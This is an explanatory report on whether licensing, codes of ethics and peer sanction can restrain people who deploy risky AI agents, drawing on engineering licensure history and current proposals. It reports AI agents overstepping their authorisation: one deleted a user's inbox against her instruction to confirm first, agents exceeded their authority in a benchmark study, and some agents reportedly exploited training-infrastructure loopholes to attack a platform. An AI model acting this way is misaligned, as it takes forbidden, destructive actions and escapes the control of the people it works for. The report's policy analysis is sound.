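# Can professional reputation and peer sanction restrain risky AI agent deployment?

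## What agents, deployers, licences and peer sanctions are

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions in outside systems, such as sending messages or changing code, with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. Almost anyone with a computer can run one. No examining board decides who is competent to do so, and none can bar someone who has done it badly from doing it again. The law, an employer, a professional body or the opinion of colleagues might still restrain careless people.

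Civil engineers work under a stricter system, in which a board can revoke their licence to practise. An engineer in British Columbia lost his or her licence over the seismic design of an 11-storey building with 90 rental homes, after a ruling that listed 18 technical defects, according to Daily Hive's *Engineer stripped of license for "incompetence" in 11-storey tower's seismic design*. Losing a licence in one place can also lead to discipline in another. The Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers and Land Surveyors disciplined one man because Missouri and Alabama had already revoked his registration. Someone who deploys a dangerous AI agent may face a lawsuit or lose a job, but holds no licence that a board could revoke.

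### Why a deployer may not see what an agent does

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the labs, the companies that train leading AI models. OpenAI defines an agent by its independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines it as a model that directs its own steps and use of tools. Most definitions share two features that matter more for restraint than the exact boundary does. The program acts on something outside itself, and it does so without waiting for a person each time.

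An agent is a language model inside a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model context, carries out the action that the model's output calls for, feeds back the result and repeats. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names two things a deployer can adjust, the action space and autonomy. The action space is everything the agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Autonomy is how far it runs between human checkpoints. Older automation follows a path that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a probabilistic model produces an agent's plan while the program is running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

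A deployer can make the agent stop and show a prompt before every action, but people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed. In a trial Anthropic ran, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and 13.6% of them caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default on most of its plans. Anthropic published these numbers to justify that change. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better, though the 97% approval rate comes from ordinary use.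 Under the new default, a deployer will often learn of an action only after it has happened.

Writing the rules in advance does not obviously help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than those asked to approve each action individually. Most of the standing rules only required the system to ask. Participants in the rule-setting group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in that group.

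A plain-language instruction is weaker still, because nothing enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a research director at Meta who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down because she could not stop it from her phone. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that she lost hundreds of messages. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox but failed on her real one because it was too large.

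Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases and ran them with four models. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and setting the models to reason harder left that rate almost unchanged. Ordinary task pressures led to more overreach (23.5%) than an attacker's malicious instructions (17.6%), so deployers cannot blame the problem on hackers. The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so 19.2% surely overstates the rate in everyday use. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0%) than those that did not (21.6%).

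### Builders, deployers and the people around them

The deployer is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it access to outside systems. The builder makes the agent tool. Yue deployed OpenClaw but did not build it. A programmer who writes an agent and runs it on a work server is both builder and deployer.

European law draws nearly the same line. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The definition of deployer excludes anyone who uses the system in a personal, non-professional activity, such as a hobbyist who runs an agent at home. This report counts hobbyists as deployers, because an agent on a home computer can write to strangers just as easily as one in an office.

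Who can restrain a deployer depends on who the deployer is. A hobbyist working alone has no manager or compliance department, and perhaps no professional reputation to protect. An employee has a manager who can withdraw access or fire them, and the agent usually runs on the company's accounts, which makes the company a deployer too. A company can write policies and pay damages, but it can also spread a decision over so many people that none of them feels responsible.

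Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that this last problem is built into agents because many parties contribute to each action, and the action is over before anyone can step in. They still think someone is to blame. When an agent deletes a company's live database, a person defined its permissions and a person authorised its use. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame the algorithm for a failure.

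All of this depends on attribution, which means establishing which person or organisation is behind an agent's action. The means of doing this are limited. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Koh, who observe that no system yet exists for identifying and registering agents. They describe making agents answerable either by tying each one to a legally responsible human or by giving it legal personhood and its own assets to pay judgments from.

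### Licences, certifications, codes and reputations

A licence is permission from the state that a person must have to practise an occupation, and the state can withdraw it. A certification attests to competence but is not required to practise. *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016) lists civil engineers among the American occupations that may require a licence. It gives computer programmers as an example of workers who might be certified, in one language or one vendor's product. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence. Among computer and mathematical workers, 6.4% held a licence and a further 6.9% held only a certification, according to the Bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. That group includes actuaries, so the 6.4% does not measure the share of programmers who are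 licensed.

The Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Licensing & Licensing Boards* notes that the body that grants a licence or certificate can withdraw it for incompetence or a breach of ethics. A programmer who loses a certificate can keep working, but an engineer who loses a licence cannot lawfully do licensed work, so even a suspended penalty can still deter misconduct. For example, the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists revoked one engineer's two licences, then stayed the revocation for three years of probation.

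A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of its members' duties, with or without penalties for breach. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson gives an example of each kind in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*. FIFA, which governs world football, banned the striker Luis Suárez for four months and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs for biting an opponent. The Modern Language Association condemns plagiarism but does not commit itself to judging cases. Ellickson thinks the association has probably chosen well, since members can cite its rule when they gossip about an offender or press a university to act.

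Gossip of that kind affects reputation, which the economist Stephan Panther describes in *Non-Legal Sanctions* (1998) as public information about a person's past behaviour that others consider before dealing with them. A peer sanction is a cost that fellow practitioners impose without legal force, such as public criticism, exclusion from a project or refusal to hire. Panther adds that peers can take away only what the law does not guarantee, such as an invitation or a job offer, so they cannot sanction someone who wants nothing from them.

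The table follows Ellickson's ordering of sanctions by who imposes them, with employers on a separate line and the entries fitted to agents.

| Who imposes the cost | Instrument | What a careless deployer can lose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Conscience, perhaps informed by a code of ethics | Peace of mind | None |
| The injured person | Complaint, refusal of further dealings, lawsuit | Custom, or damages | Only through a court |
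| Fellow practitioners | Peer sanction, by way of reputation | Standing, collaborators, job offers | None |
| A professional body | Enforced code of ethics, certification | Membership or a certificate | None over the right to work |
| An employer | Workplace rules | Access to systems, or the job | That of the employment contract |
| The state | Licence, liability law, criminal law | The right to practise, money, liberty | Full |

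### What counts as risky deployment

In this report, a deployment is risky when overly broad permissions, weak supervision or missing safeguards expose third parties to harm they did not accept. Permissions are too broad when they allow actions the job does not need. Supervision is weak when the agent runs for hours with nobody watching who could stop it. Safeguards include backups, spending limits and a trial on copied data.

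The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a deployment can be risky even if it causes no harm. For example, an agent that could have sent a customer list to strangers put those customers at risk even if it never did.

The mention of third parties also narrows the definition. The Act recognises, in a passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, that a system may affect people other than its deployer. Yue's accident is at the edge of the definition or outside it, because the harm fell almost entirely on Yue, who had chosen to run the agent. Whether an agent disobeys its owner is a separate question from whether it endangers third parties. An agent that archives a few of its owner's newsletters without permission has overstepped, in the sense that Zhang and colleagues measure, but has hurt no outsider. One that sends ten thousand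 strangers a false invoice on its owner's orders puts outsiders at risk without disobeying.

Acceptance is the weak point in this definition, because a person who writes to a company expects someone there to read the letter but may not expect a program to answer it.

### One mailbox, before and after

Suppose Marta, a software engineer at a small property company, connects an agent to the office mailbox to clear a backlog of tenants' questions. The approval prompts slow it down, so she turns them off and lets it read, send and delete emails without asking her. Over a weekend, it answers a question about a deposit with an email to forty people and attaches a spreadsheet of every tenant's bank details.

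If the state required a licence for this work, the company could not legally have given the job to someone without one. Marta would have risked her livelihood when she chose the settings, because a board could suspend her afterwards. A certification course might have taught her to withhold the permission to send, but nobody could have made her take it, and she could keep working if she lost the certificate. A code of ethics might have made her hesitate. After the harm, her critics could quote it, and her professional body, if she belonged to one, could expel her for breaching it.

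A colleague who noticed the settings on Friday could have objected, which was probably the easiest remedy in the story. By Monday, peers can only criticise her or decline to work with her, and only if they learn that she was responsible. The forty recipients see the company's address and may not know that an agent wrote to them.

A blameless review looks for causes in the system and does not punish people for honest errors. Reviewers would start by asking why the tool let her remove every check at once and why the bank details were in the mailbox at all. The review would come too late for these tenants but may protect future ones. Making the company liable gives its managers a reason to restrict the mailbox beforehand, and a successful claim afterwards compensates the tenants, which no other instrument here does.

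If Marta had run the same agent at home, on a personal mailbox full of other people's letters, her employer and the company's money would not have been involved. Her conscience, the general law and her peers' opinion of her could still have restrained her.

### Five positions and three questions of fact

People disagree about which approach to rely on in cases like Marta's. Advocates of licensing want the state to decide who may build or deploy agents that could hurt the public, and to remove those who prove unfit. Opponents of licensing would keep the field open to anyone. Those who favour informal sanction would leave discipline to fellow practitioners, who understand the work and can act without waiting for a legislature. Supporters of blameless review distrust punishment because people who fear it hide details that others need to learn from. Some would hold the company responsible instead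 of the engineer, since the company sets the deadlines and takes the profits.

Much of this disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can address, though part of it is about fairness, which evidence cannot settle. The first question is whether codes of ethics change what engineers do. If they do not, a professional body without penalties has little to offer. The second is whether deployers change course when peers object, as advocates of informal sanction assume. The third is whether AI labs reward risky deployment with jobs. If a reckless agent can attract enough attention to get its maker a job offer, the prospect of a salary could outweigh colleagues' disapproval.

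## The case for licensing the people who build and deploy

A board that can take away someone's right to work has more power over them than disapproving colleagues do, because another employer can't undo the penalty by offering them a job. American engineers have worked under such boards for more than a century. People who want licences for software work, and now for AI work, mostly want to copy parts of that system.

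### How an engineer earns a licence and what the seal means

Americans call a licensed engineer a Professional Engineer, or PE. According to IEEE's *PE Certification Your Guide to Licensure* (2025), a candidate earns a degree from an accredited engineering programme, passes the Fundamentals of Engineering exam around graduation and then typically spends four years in progressively more demanding work. Every state requires the four years, usually under a PE's supervision, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The last step is a second exam, on principles and practice. Oklahoma lets candidates take it early, but the state's board must still approve and verify their experience. An exam can show whether a candidate knows how to calculate a load, but a supervisor can also see whether the candidate takes the trouble to do it at work.

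Licensed engineers put a personal seal on their plans, and the seal has the legal force of a signature. The *2005 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2005) make licensees personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal. State boards hear complaints and can suspend or revoke licences, and many can also impose fines. Licensing laws exempt some people, notably manufacturers' employees who work on their employer's own products, which engineers call the industrial exemption.

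Wyoming passed the first state engineering licensing law in 1907, and Louisiana and Florida were among the states that followed. According to *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers, people with no engineering background had been filing large numbers of mining permits. No disaster prompted the law. The state engineer who had championed it later reported a change in "the character of maps and plans" that applicants filed. This is one official's opinion of his own reform, and it is evidence about paperwork rather than safety.

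### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell while 1,500 to 2,000 people were there. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm GCE, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, a GCE employee who was also licensed, ran the project day to day.

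The original design hung both walkways from the same six steel rods, which ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. Each walkway's connections to the rods carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower. The upper connections then had to carry both walkways, which doubled their load. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) cites an estimate that even the original connections could bear only 60% of what the building code required. After the change, they could bear about 30%, according to Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel.

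Nobody did the calculation that would have revealed this. Duncan approved the change and told a technician who asked about it that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". Gillum relied on his staff. An outside firm that drew up the fabricator's plans assumed that someone had already designed the connection. Duncan and Gillum had another chance to catch the problem when the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid GCE extra to check the design of the whole atrium. They checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

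The Missouri board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued 442 pages of findings. The board then revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter, Dies* dates the revocations to 1986, five years after the collapse. The appeal court upheld them in 1988.

Gillum argued that he should not lose his licence over Duncan's mistakes, and that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that Missouri law placed responsibility on a named engineer, who could not pass it to anyone else after sealing the plans. They also held that the two men could have been disciplined even if nothing had collapsed, because their offence was indifference to a duty. A negligence lawsuit requires an injury, but a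 board with the same power over AI could discipline someone whose agent put strangers at risk, even if by luck no one was harmed.

ASCE was more lenient. Hoke recounts that its conduct committee recommended expelling the engineer who had sealed the plans, but its board of direction called him "vicariously responsible" without finding gross negligence, and suspended his membership for three years. A professional society can discipline only its members, so ASCE could do nothing about Duncan, who had not joined. The state board had authority over both men.

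Gillum and Duncan were both licensed when they approved the drawings, so licensing did not prevent what was then the country's worst structural collapse. The board did revoke the licenses of both engineers for ignoring their duty, and it settled who was responsible. One case cannot show whether the penalty made other engineers more careful. Paul Munger, who chaired the board, told ENR that people at the Hyatt had delegated responsibility but nobody had really accepted it. Someone who blames an AI agent for what it did with the permissions he gave it is making much the same excuse as Gillum, and a seal rule would not allow that excuse.

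### Why software might qualify

David Parnas, a software researcher who held a Canadian engineering licence, explained in 2002 when an occupation needs licensing. Its practitioners deal directly with the public, and most people cannot tell an expert from an impostor. Good work requires an organised body of knowledge, learned from books and supervised practice, and errors can do a great deal of harm. There is also a code of practice to enforce, and the enforcers must be able to stop a negligent practitioner from offering services to the public.

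Parnas thought these conditions now applied to software as much as to medicine or law. Software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, and engineers used it to design other dangerous products. He blamed most software failures on programmers who did not apply simple, well-accepted design principles, many of whom had never heard of them.

The condition about knowledge is the doubtful one, and Parnas more or less conceded this. Nobody had settled what every software engineer should know. Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software, but most had trained in fields such as electrical engineering and few in computer science. Parnas thought many of them lacked essential knowledge. A licence that tests the wrong things may be worse than none, because clients will trust it.

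Canada went further than most countries in treating software engineering as a branch of engineering. The word "engineering" was already legally restricted there, and the national council of engineering regulators took legal action against Memorial University of Newfoundland because its computer science department offered a programme called "Software Engineering". The council also argued that only licensed engineers should be allowed to practise software engineering. In June 2001 the engineers' accreditation board approved software programmes at three universities, whose graduates could then earn a licence. That September a rival body, set up by Canada's main association of software professionals, accredited a fourth programme, but its approval did not lead to a licence. Most Canadians who called themselves software engineers at the time were unlicensed.

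If the law restricts only a job title, an employer can hire an unlicensed person and call the job something else. For bridges and similar structures, the law also requires a licensed engineer's seal on the design. Parnas called such rules "demand-side legislation", which stops the customer from using anyone else. As of 2002, Canada had made no progress on deciding which software projects would need a seal. For AI agents, requiring a seal would matter far more than restricting the title, since someone who may not use the title "engineer" can still connect an agent to a payment system.

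Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, made a more hesitant case for licensing in the United States. Frailey suspected that the law would require a licence only for a few purposes affecting health and safety, and accepted that a licence guarantees nothing. Frailey nevertheless argued that laypeople could not judge the skill involved, and that licensing would force the computing profession to define and organise its knowledge. Parnas wanted the body of knowledge settled before anyone relied on the licence, whereas Frailey hoped that licensing would help to settle it. The same disagreement has come up again over AI.

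Steve McConnell's 1999 book *After the Gold Rush* called for a software profession and compared architects with carpenters. *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Bellack, 2026) revives the comparison, with AI coding agents as the carpenters. Building plans need an architect's stamp but not a carpenter's. If the comparison holds, licensing should apply to whoever designs the system and directs the agents, however little code they write.

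### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

The most developed proposal for AI is by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) would require a licence, preferably federal, to build commercial AI products. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

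Sharma starts from the premise that harmful AI comes from bad engineering decisions. The main example is the rush of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 in 2020, when some teams built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Reviewers later examined 62 of these diagnostic and prognostic models and found none fit for clinical use. Sharma says AI engineers either do not know how to build better systems or are told not to. An exam could help with lack of knowledge but not with a manager's deadline, so the proposal needs a second mechanism.

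The next premises rule out the alternatives. Companies are competing and will not slow down voluntarily. Governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules, update them too slowly and give in to lobbyists. Lawsuits fail because victims struggle to prove harm and causation, and because Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, blocks some claims. That leaves the engineers, who know the technology best and would be the first to learn of a better safety method.

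Sharma argues for the board by ruling out alternatives, including government, but the board would still depend on government. Congress would have to create it, and officials would have to fund it, appoint members of the public to it and resist the industry's attempts to capture it. Sharma can fairly answer that setting up a board takes much less technical knowledge than writing its standards. But officials would still need the will to stand up to the companies, and Sharma's complaint was partly that they lack it.

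Sharma also replies to the objection that AI is too young to have professional standards. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts for this reason that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care. Sharma argues, much as Frailey did, that an immature field needs licensing to mature. The precedent is American medicine, which had many untrained practitioners in the mid-1800s and improved as it adopted licences. But medical schools were lengthening their courses, hiring full-time professors and introducing entrance exams in the same period, and Sharma's account does not separate the effect of licensing from that of better teaching.

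Under the licensing proposed in *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), engineers would owe a duty to third parties as well as to customers, and could not sign it away in a contract. This suits AI agents, since the people they hurt are often strangers to the deployer. Sharma would also borrow the engineer's seal, so that whoever gave final approval to an AI product would answer for all the work behind it, from the training data to the safety tests. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional board, which could order probation or a fine and, in the worst cases, suspend or revoke the licence.

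### Grounds to refuse an employer

For employees, the most important claim is that a licence would let them refuse unsafe instructions. At present, an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety check can argue, comply or leave. A licensed engineer could answer that skipping it would be malpractice. Sharma compares this to a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if care would fall below the professional standard. Likewise, if AI engineers banned the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its staff to release one. Engineers who left would keep their licences, and employers would have a financial reason not to make such demands because they would probably pay for malpractice insurance.

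Licensing could help engineers refuse risky deployments, but only if the rules are specific enough to quote to a manager. "No agent may delete customer records without a tested backup" would be specific enough, while "do no harm" is too vague. Sharma, however, describes the existing standards for AI as threadbare compared with medicine's. A demand-side rule must also prevent the employer from giving the task to someone without a licence. Even then, a manager could find another pretext to dismiss an engineer who refused.

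Having grounds to refuse also helps only people who want to refuse. Nobody ordered Duncan and Gillum to skip the calculations, and they did not do a check that their client had paid extra for.

Sharma's proposal would also give engineers some protection in court. In an ordinary negligence case a jury may ignore the customs of a trade, but in a malpractice case it would have to judge a licensed engineer by the profession's customary practice. But that practice may be bad. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost every prompt, and if that counted as customary supervision, a careless deployer could use it as a defence. The judges in the Hyatt case rejected custom as an excuse because a Missouri statute imposed a stricter duty. A licensing law for AI would need clear written duties from the start, or it could protect the people it was meant to restrain.

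### The BCS and Bellack on agents

The two newest arguments date from the autumn of 2026 and respond to AI agents. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, called on the industry to professionalise at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reports that Logan compared AI with medicine, law, architecture and engineering. She said those fields acquired qualifications, codes and oversight because societies learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. BCS leads a government-backed consortium laying the foundations for a profession of AI assurance, whose members would check whether AI systems are safe and do what their suppliers claim.

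In the remarks O'Sullivan quotes, Logan asked for standards, professional expectations, independent scrutiny and "regulation where it is needed", which is closer to certification than to a compulsory licence. Four in five BCS members surveyed by the institute said they wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. That suggests people would join a voluntary scheme, but members of a professional body are probably keener on such schemes than other developers, and careless developers are the least likely to sign up.

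Logan pointed to recent cases of agents taking over systems. According to O'Sullivan, roughly 700 OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after exploiting loopholes in their own training infrastructure. The case shows how hard it would be to define which work requires a licence. Sharma would require a licence for training models but exempt engineers who explore the technology in research labs, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that an accident during training fell into either category.

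Software companies used to give new engineers small jobs, such as fixing minor bugs, and trust them with larger ones as they improved. This limited what a beginner could break, though few people thought of it as a safety measure. An engineer with a team of coding agents can now build a whole system alone, and Bellack writes that a junior with such a team could "wreak exponentially more havoc". Architecture firms, by contrast, start juniors on analysis and visualisation, and licensed architects review their work until they can take responsibility for detailed plans. Getting a licence usually takes more than a decade from the start of university and requires a degree, a six-part exam and, in many places, documented experience.

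Bellack's evidence is thin. It consists of a conversation with an architect and the example of the head of engineering at a small company, who could cut a team of ten to three or four. The reasoning is still sound, although "exponentially" overstates the increase. Suppose that each task an agent carries out has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, independently of the others. An engineer who hands out ten tasks has about a 10% chance of at least one accident, and one who hands out a hundred has about a 63% chance. The expected number of accidents rises in proportion to the number of tasks, from 0.1 to 1, which is still a serious increase.

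A licence would reduce the danger only if training lowers the chance of an accident on each task. Training might help when accidents come from ignorance, since an engineer can learn to restrict permissions or to test on copied data. But Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, when they were tired, and passing an exam years earlier would not have kept them alert. Summer Yue, the alignment researcher, could surely have passed any licensing exam, yet her agent still deleted her emails.

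### A hobbyist with an agent at home

Suppose Owen, a retired accountant, downloads an open-source agent, connects it to a commercial AI model and his email account, and tells it to sell his old cameras. Overnight it emails thousands of strangers and bills some of them for cameras they never ordered.

Owen would not need a licence under Sharma's proposal, because he sells no AI product and does not present himself to the public as an expert. The proposal exempts open-source work, so the volunteers who wrote the agent would not need one either. Engineers at the company that trained the model would be licensed, but they did not choose Owen's settings. The table applies the proposal to Owen and to others who build or deploy agents.

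| Person | Would Sharma's licence cover them? |
|---|---|
| Engineer who trains a model that a lab sells | Yes |
| Engineer at a start-up who builds a commercial agent on someone else's model | Probably, depending on how the board defines AI engineering |
| Volunteer who writes an open-source agent | No |
| Academic researcher who experiments with agents | No |
| Employee who connects a bought agent to the office mailbox | Probably not, since this is deploying and not building |
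| Hobbyist who runs an agent at home | No |

Parnas's conditions explain why most of the deployers in the table fall outside the licence. Licensing protects clients who must choose a practitioner but cannot judge one. Owen has no clients, and the strangers who received his agent's emails never chose him, so a certificate would have been no use to them. Only the condition about harm clearly applies to him.

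Lawmakers could also license deployers much as they license drivers, with a short test instead of the degree and four years' supervised work required for a professional licence. Owen might learn from this to set a limit on outgoing messages. But to enforce the requirement, officials would have to find the person behind each agent, and agents don't yet have an equivalent of number plates. A narrower law could require a licensed engineer's seal on deployments in places such as hospitals, power networks and banks, as the law already does for bridges. It would cover some of the most dangerous uses, but not deployments like Owen's.

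Licensing builders could still restrain Owen indirectly. If a licensed engineer had to seal every commercial agent, that engineer would have good reason to include a sending limit that was hard to switch off. Owen would then be safer with a commercial product, but his agent was free and open source, and he could remove any built-in limit. If he also ran it on a downloaded model from a foreign company, an American board might have no authority over anyone involved.

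## The case against licensing, and why software never adopted it

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. In 2019, the council that runs America's engineering exams dropped its software exam because so few people took it. Opponents of licensing made most of their arguments early in that period, and some apply to AI agents much better than others.

### Texas tries it

In the 1990s companies began awarding titles such as "certified system engineer" to people who completed their courses. This worried the state engineering boards, almost all of which had a legal duty to restrict the word "engineering". According to *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, in Communications of the ACM, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers was seriously considering licensing software engineers by 1997, and some of its members expected to treat software as a branch of electrical engineering.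 The board then consulted the state's computing community, including Dennis Frailey, who later argued for licensing in print. In June 1998 it recognised software engineering as a separate discipline. The article predicted that licensing would probably spread to most of the country.

The Texas board needed an exam, so it asked for help from the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners. The two had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. ACM appointed an advisory panel, which asked the board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers. "To assure the public safety," they replied. The panel agreed that no test could do that. Software had no equivalent of the building codes that an architect's drawings must satisfy, according to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications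 of the ACM.

Some members of the panel thought that states would license software engineers anyway and that ACM should help them do it well. Some hoped, as Frailey did, that licensing would help the field mature. The majority feared that ACM's involvement would convince the public that engineers knew how to guarantee safe software. In May 1999 ACM's governing council sided with the majority, called licensing "premature" and stopped helping with the exam.

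ACM stayed on a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that was trying to define what software engineers should know. Over the next year, ACM's council came to believe that the committee was mostly serving the Texas request, and in June 2000 ACM left. ACM (2002) later said that it still wanted a true IT profession, and that a field can be a profession without licensing.

Texas kept licensing software engineers. Until 2006 applicants could qualify on experience alone, and after that they had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. The Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the National Society of Professional Engineers developed a dedicated software exam, which opened in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth, according to NCEES, the council of state boards that ran it. The council discontinued the exam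 after April 2019.

In NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, gave two reasons for the decision. Few people with software degrees were taking the fundamentals exam that comes before the PE exam, and the state boards were not regulating software work, so engineers had little reason to want the licence. An ACM task force had described both problems more than fifteen years earlier.

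### The industrial exemption

ACM had set up the task force to study safety-critical software, which can injure or kill people when it fails. John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired it. The other members were a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices and experts in aircraft software, software testing and ethics. They interviewed supporters and opponents of licensing, including the head of NSPE. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2002, reports their unanimous conclusion that licensing software engineers as Professional Engineers would be impractical, would not protect the public and might do harm.

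Their most damaging point was that licensing would miss the people it was meant to cover. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for companies or the federal government. Companies write almost all safety-critical software, so the law would have covered consultants and teachers but not the people who programmed pacemakers and aircraft. The exemption also helps to explain why so few engineers are licensed. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a licence, because states require a licensed engineer to authorise designs for roads and buildings, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

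*The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) traces the exemption to a bargain. Engineering societies pushed for licences in the early 1900s. Employers mostly resisted strict rules but were willing to accept licensing if they could still use unlicensed people for most tasks. Hur and colleagues estimate that 31% of civil engineers and 9% of electrical engineers were licensed in 2012.

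The exemption cannot fully explain why the software exam failed. Chemical engineers in industry are exempt too, yet 317 people took the chemical exam for the first time in 2017, compared with 15 for the software exam. But chemical engineers usually have a degree that prepares them for the fundamentals exam.

This is an objection to the law as the states wrote it, and legislators could repeal the exemption. Until they do, an engineer who builds an agent at a lab needs no licence, and neither does an employee who connects one to the office mailbox. Sharma's proposed licence for AI engineers would have to cover employees, since they build nearly all commercial AI. So its supporters would have to win an argument that the engineering societies settled by compromise a century ago, and the labs would surely ask for the same compromise.

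Knight and Leveson also asked who would count as a software engineer. They listed designers, coders, testers and project managers, and wondered about people who use a spreadsheet or set up a company's accounting system. Any licence would raise this problem, and agents make it worse because a person can now configure a powerful system in plain English. But the task force had already noted that on a construction project only the engineer who authorises the design needs a licence, and a seal rule for agents in hospitals or banks would work the same way.

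### An exam on fluid mechanics

The morning session of the eight-hour fundamentals exam covered chemistry, thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and other subjects that computer science students rarely took. In the afternoon candidates could choose a specialist paper, but only in a subject that at least 100 accredited departments taught. Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the United States. Many good software engineers had no computing degree.

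This problem was specific to the PE licence, so a new licence with its own exam would avoid it. The problem remains for anyone who hopes to save time by bringing AI engineers into the existing system. When the software exam closed, Aaron Collins, an engineering dean on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, recommended the computer engineering exam instead. That exam covers computer security and the software built into machines, but candidates must still pass the fundamentals exam first.

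A PE also needs a licence in every state where he or she practises, and most states charged $80 to $200 a year at the time. Software companies work and sell across the country. A federal licence, which Sharma would prefer, would solve this within the United States but would do nothing about agents run from abroad.

The slow pace of revision is harder to fix. The boards took about three years to update an exam, and most states let engineers keep a licence for life. Someone who graduated in 1970 and learned nothing afterwards could still have approved safety-critical software in 2002. Exams in any fast-moving field have this weakness, and agents change faster than software did then. In 2025, an examiner might have expected candidates to say that a person should approve each of a coding agent's actions, but in 2026 Anthropic made an automated checker the default.

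Licensing exams might partly avoid going out of date by testing the simple principles that Parnas accused programmers of ignoring, which last longer than products. An exam could test whether candidates know to withhold permissions that an agent does not need, or to keep a backup that the agent cannot delete. Compulsory refresher courses, which some states already required, would help license holders keep up with what does change.

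The task force also objected to multiple-choice exams. Candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking, so NCEES asked only questions with one demonstrably correct answer, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could measure skill with dangerous systems. An exam on AI agents might measure skill better. Examiners could give each candidate a badly configured agent and a copy of an office mailbox, let the candidate change the settings, and then count how many private files the agent leaks. That score would be objective, though a candidate who is careful in an exam may still be careless at work.

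### What would the exam test?

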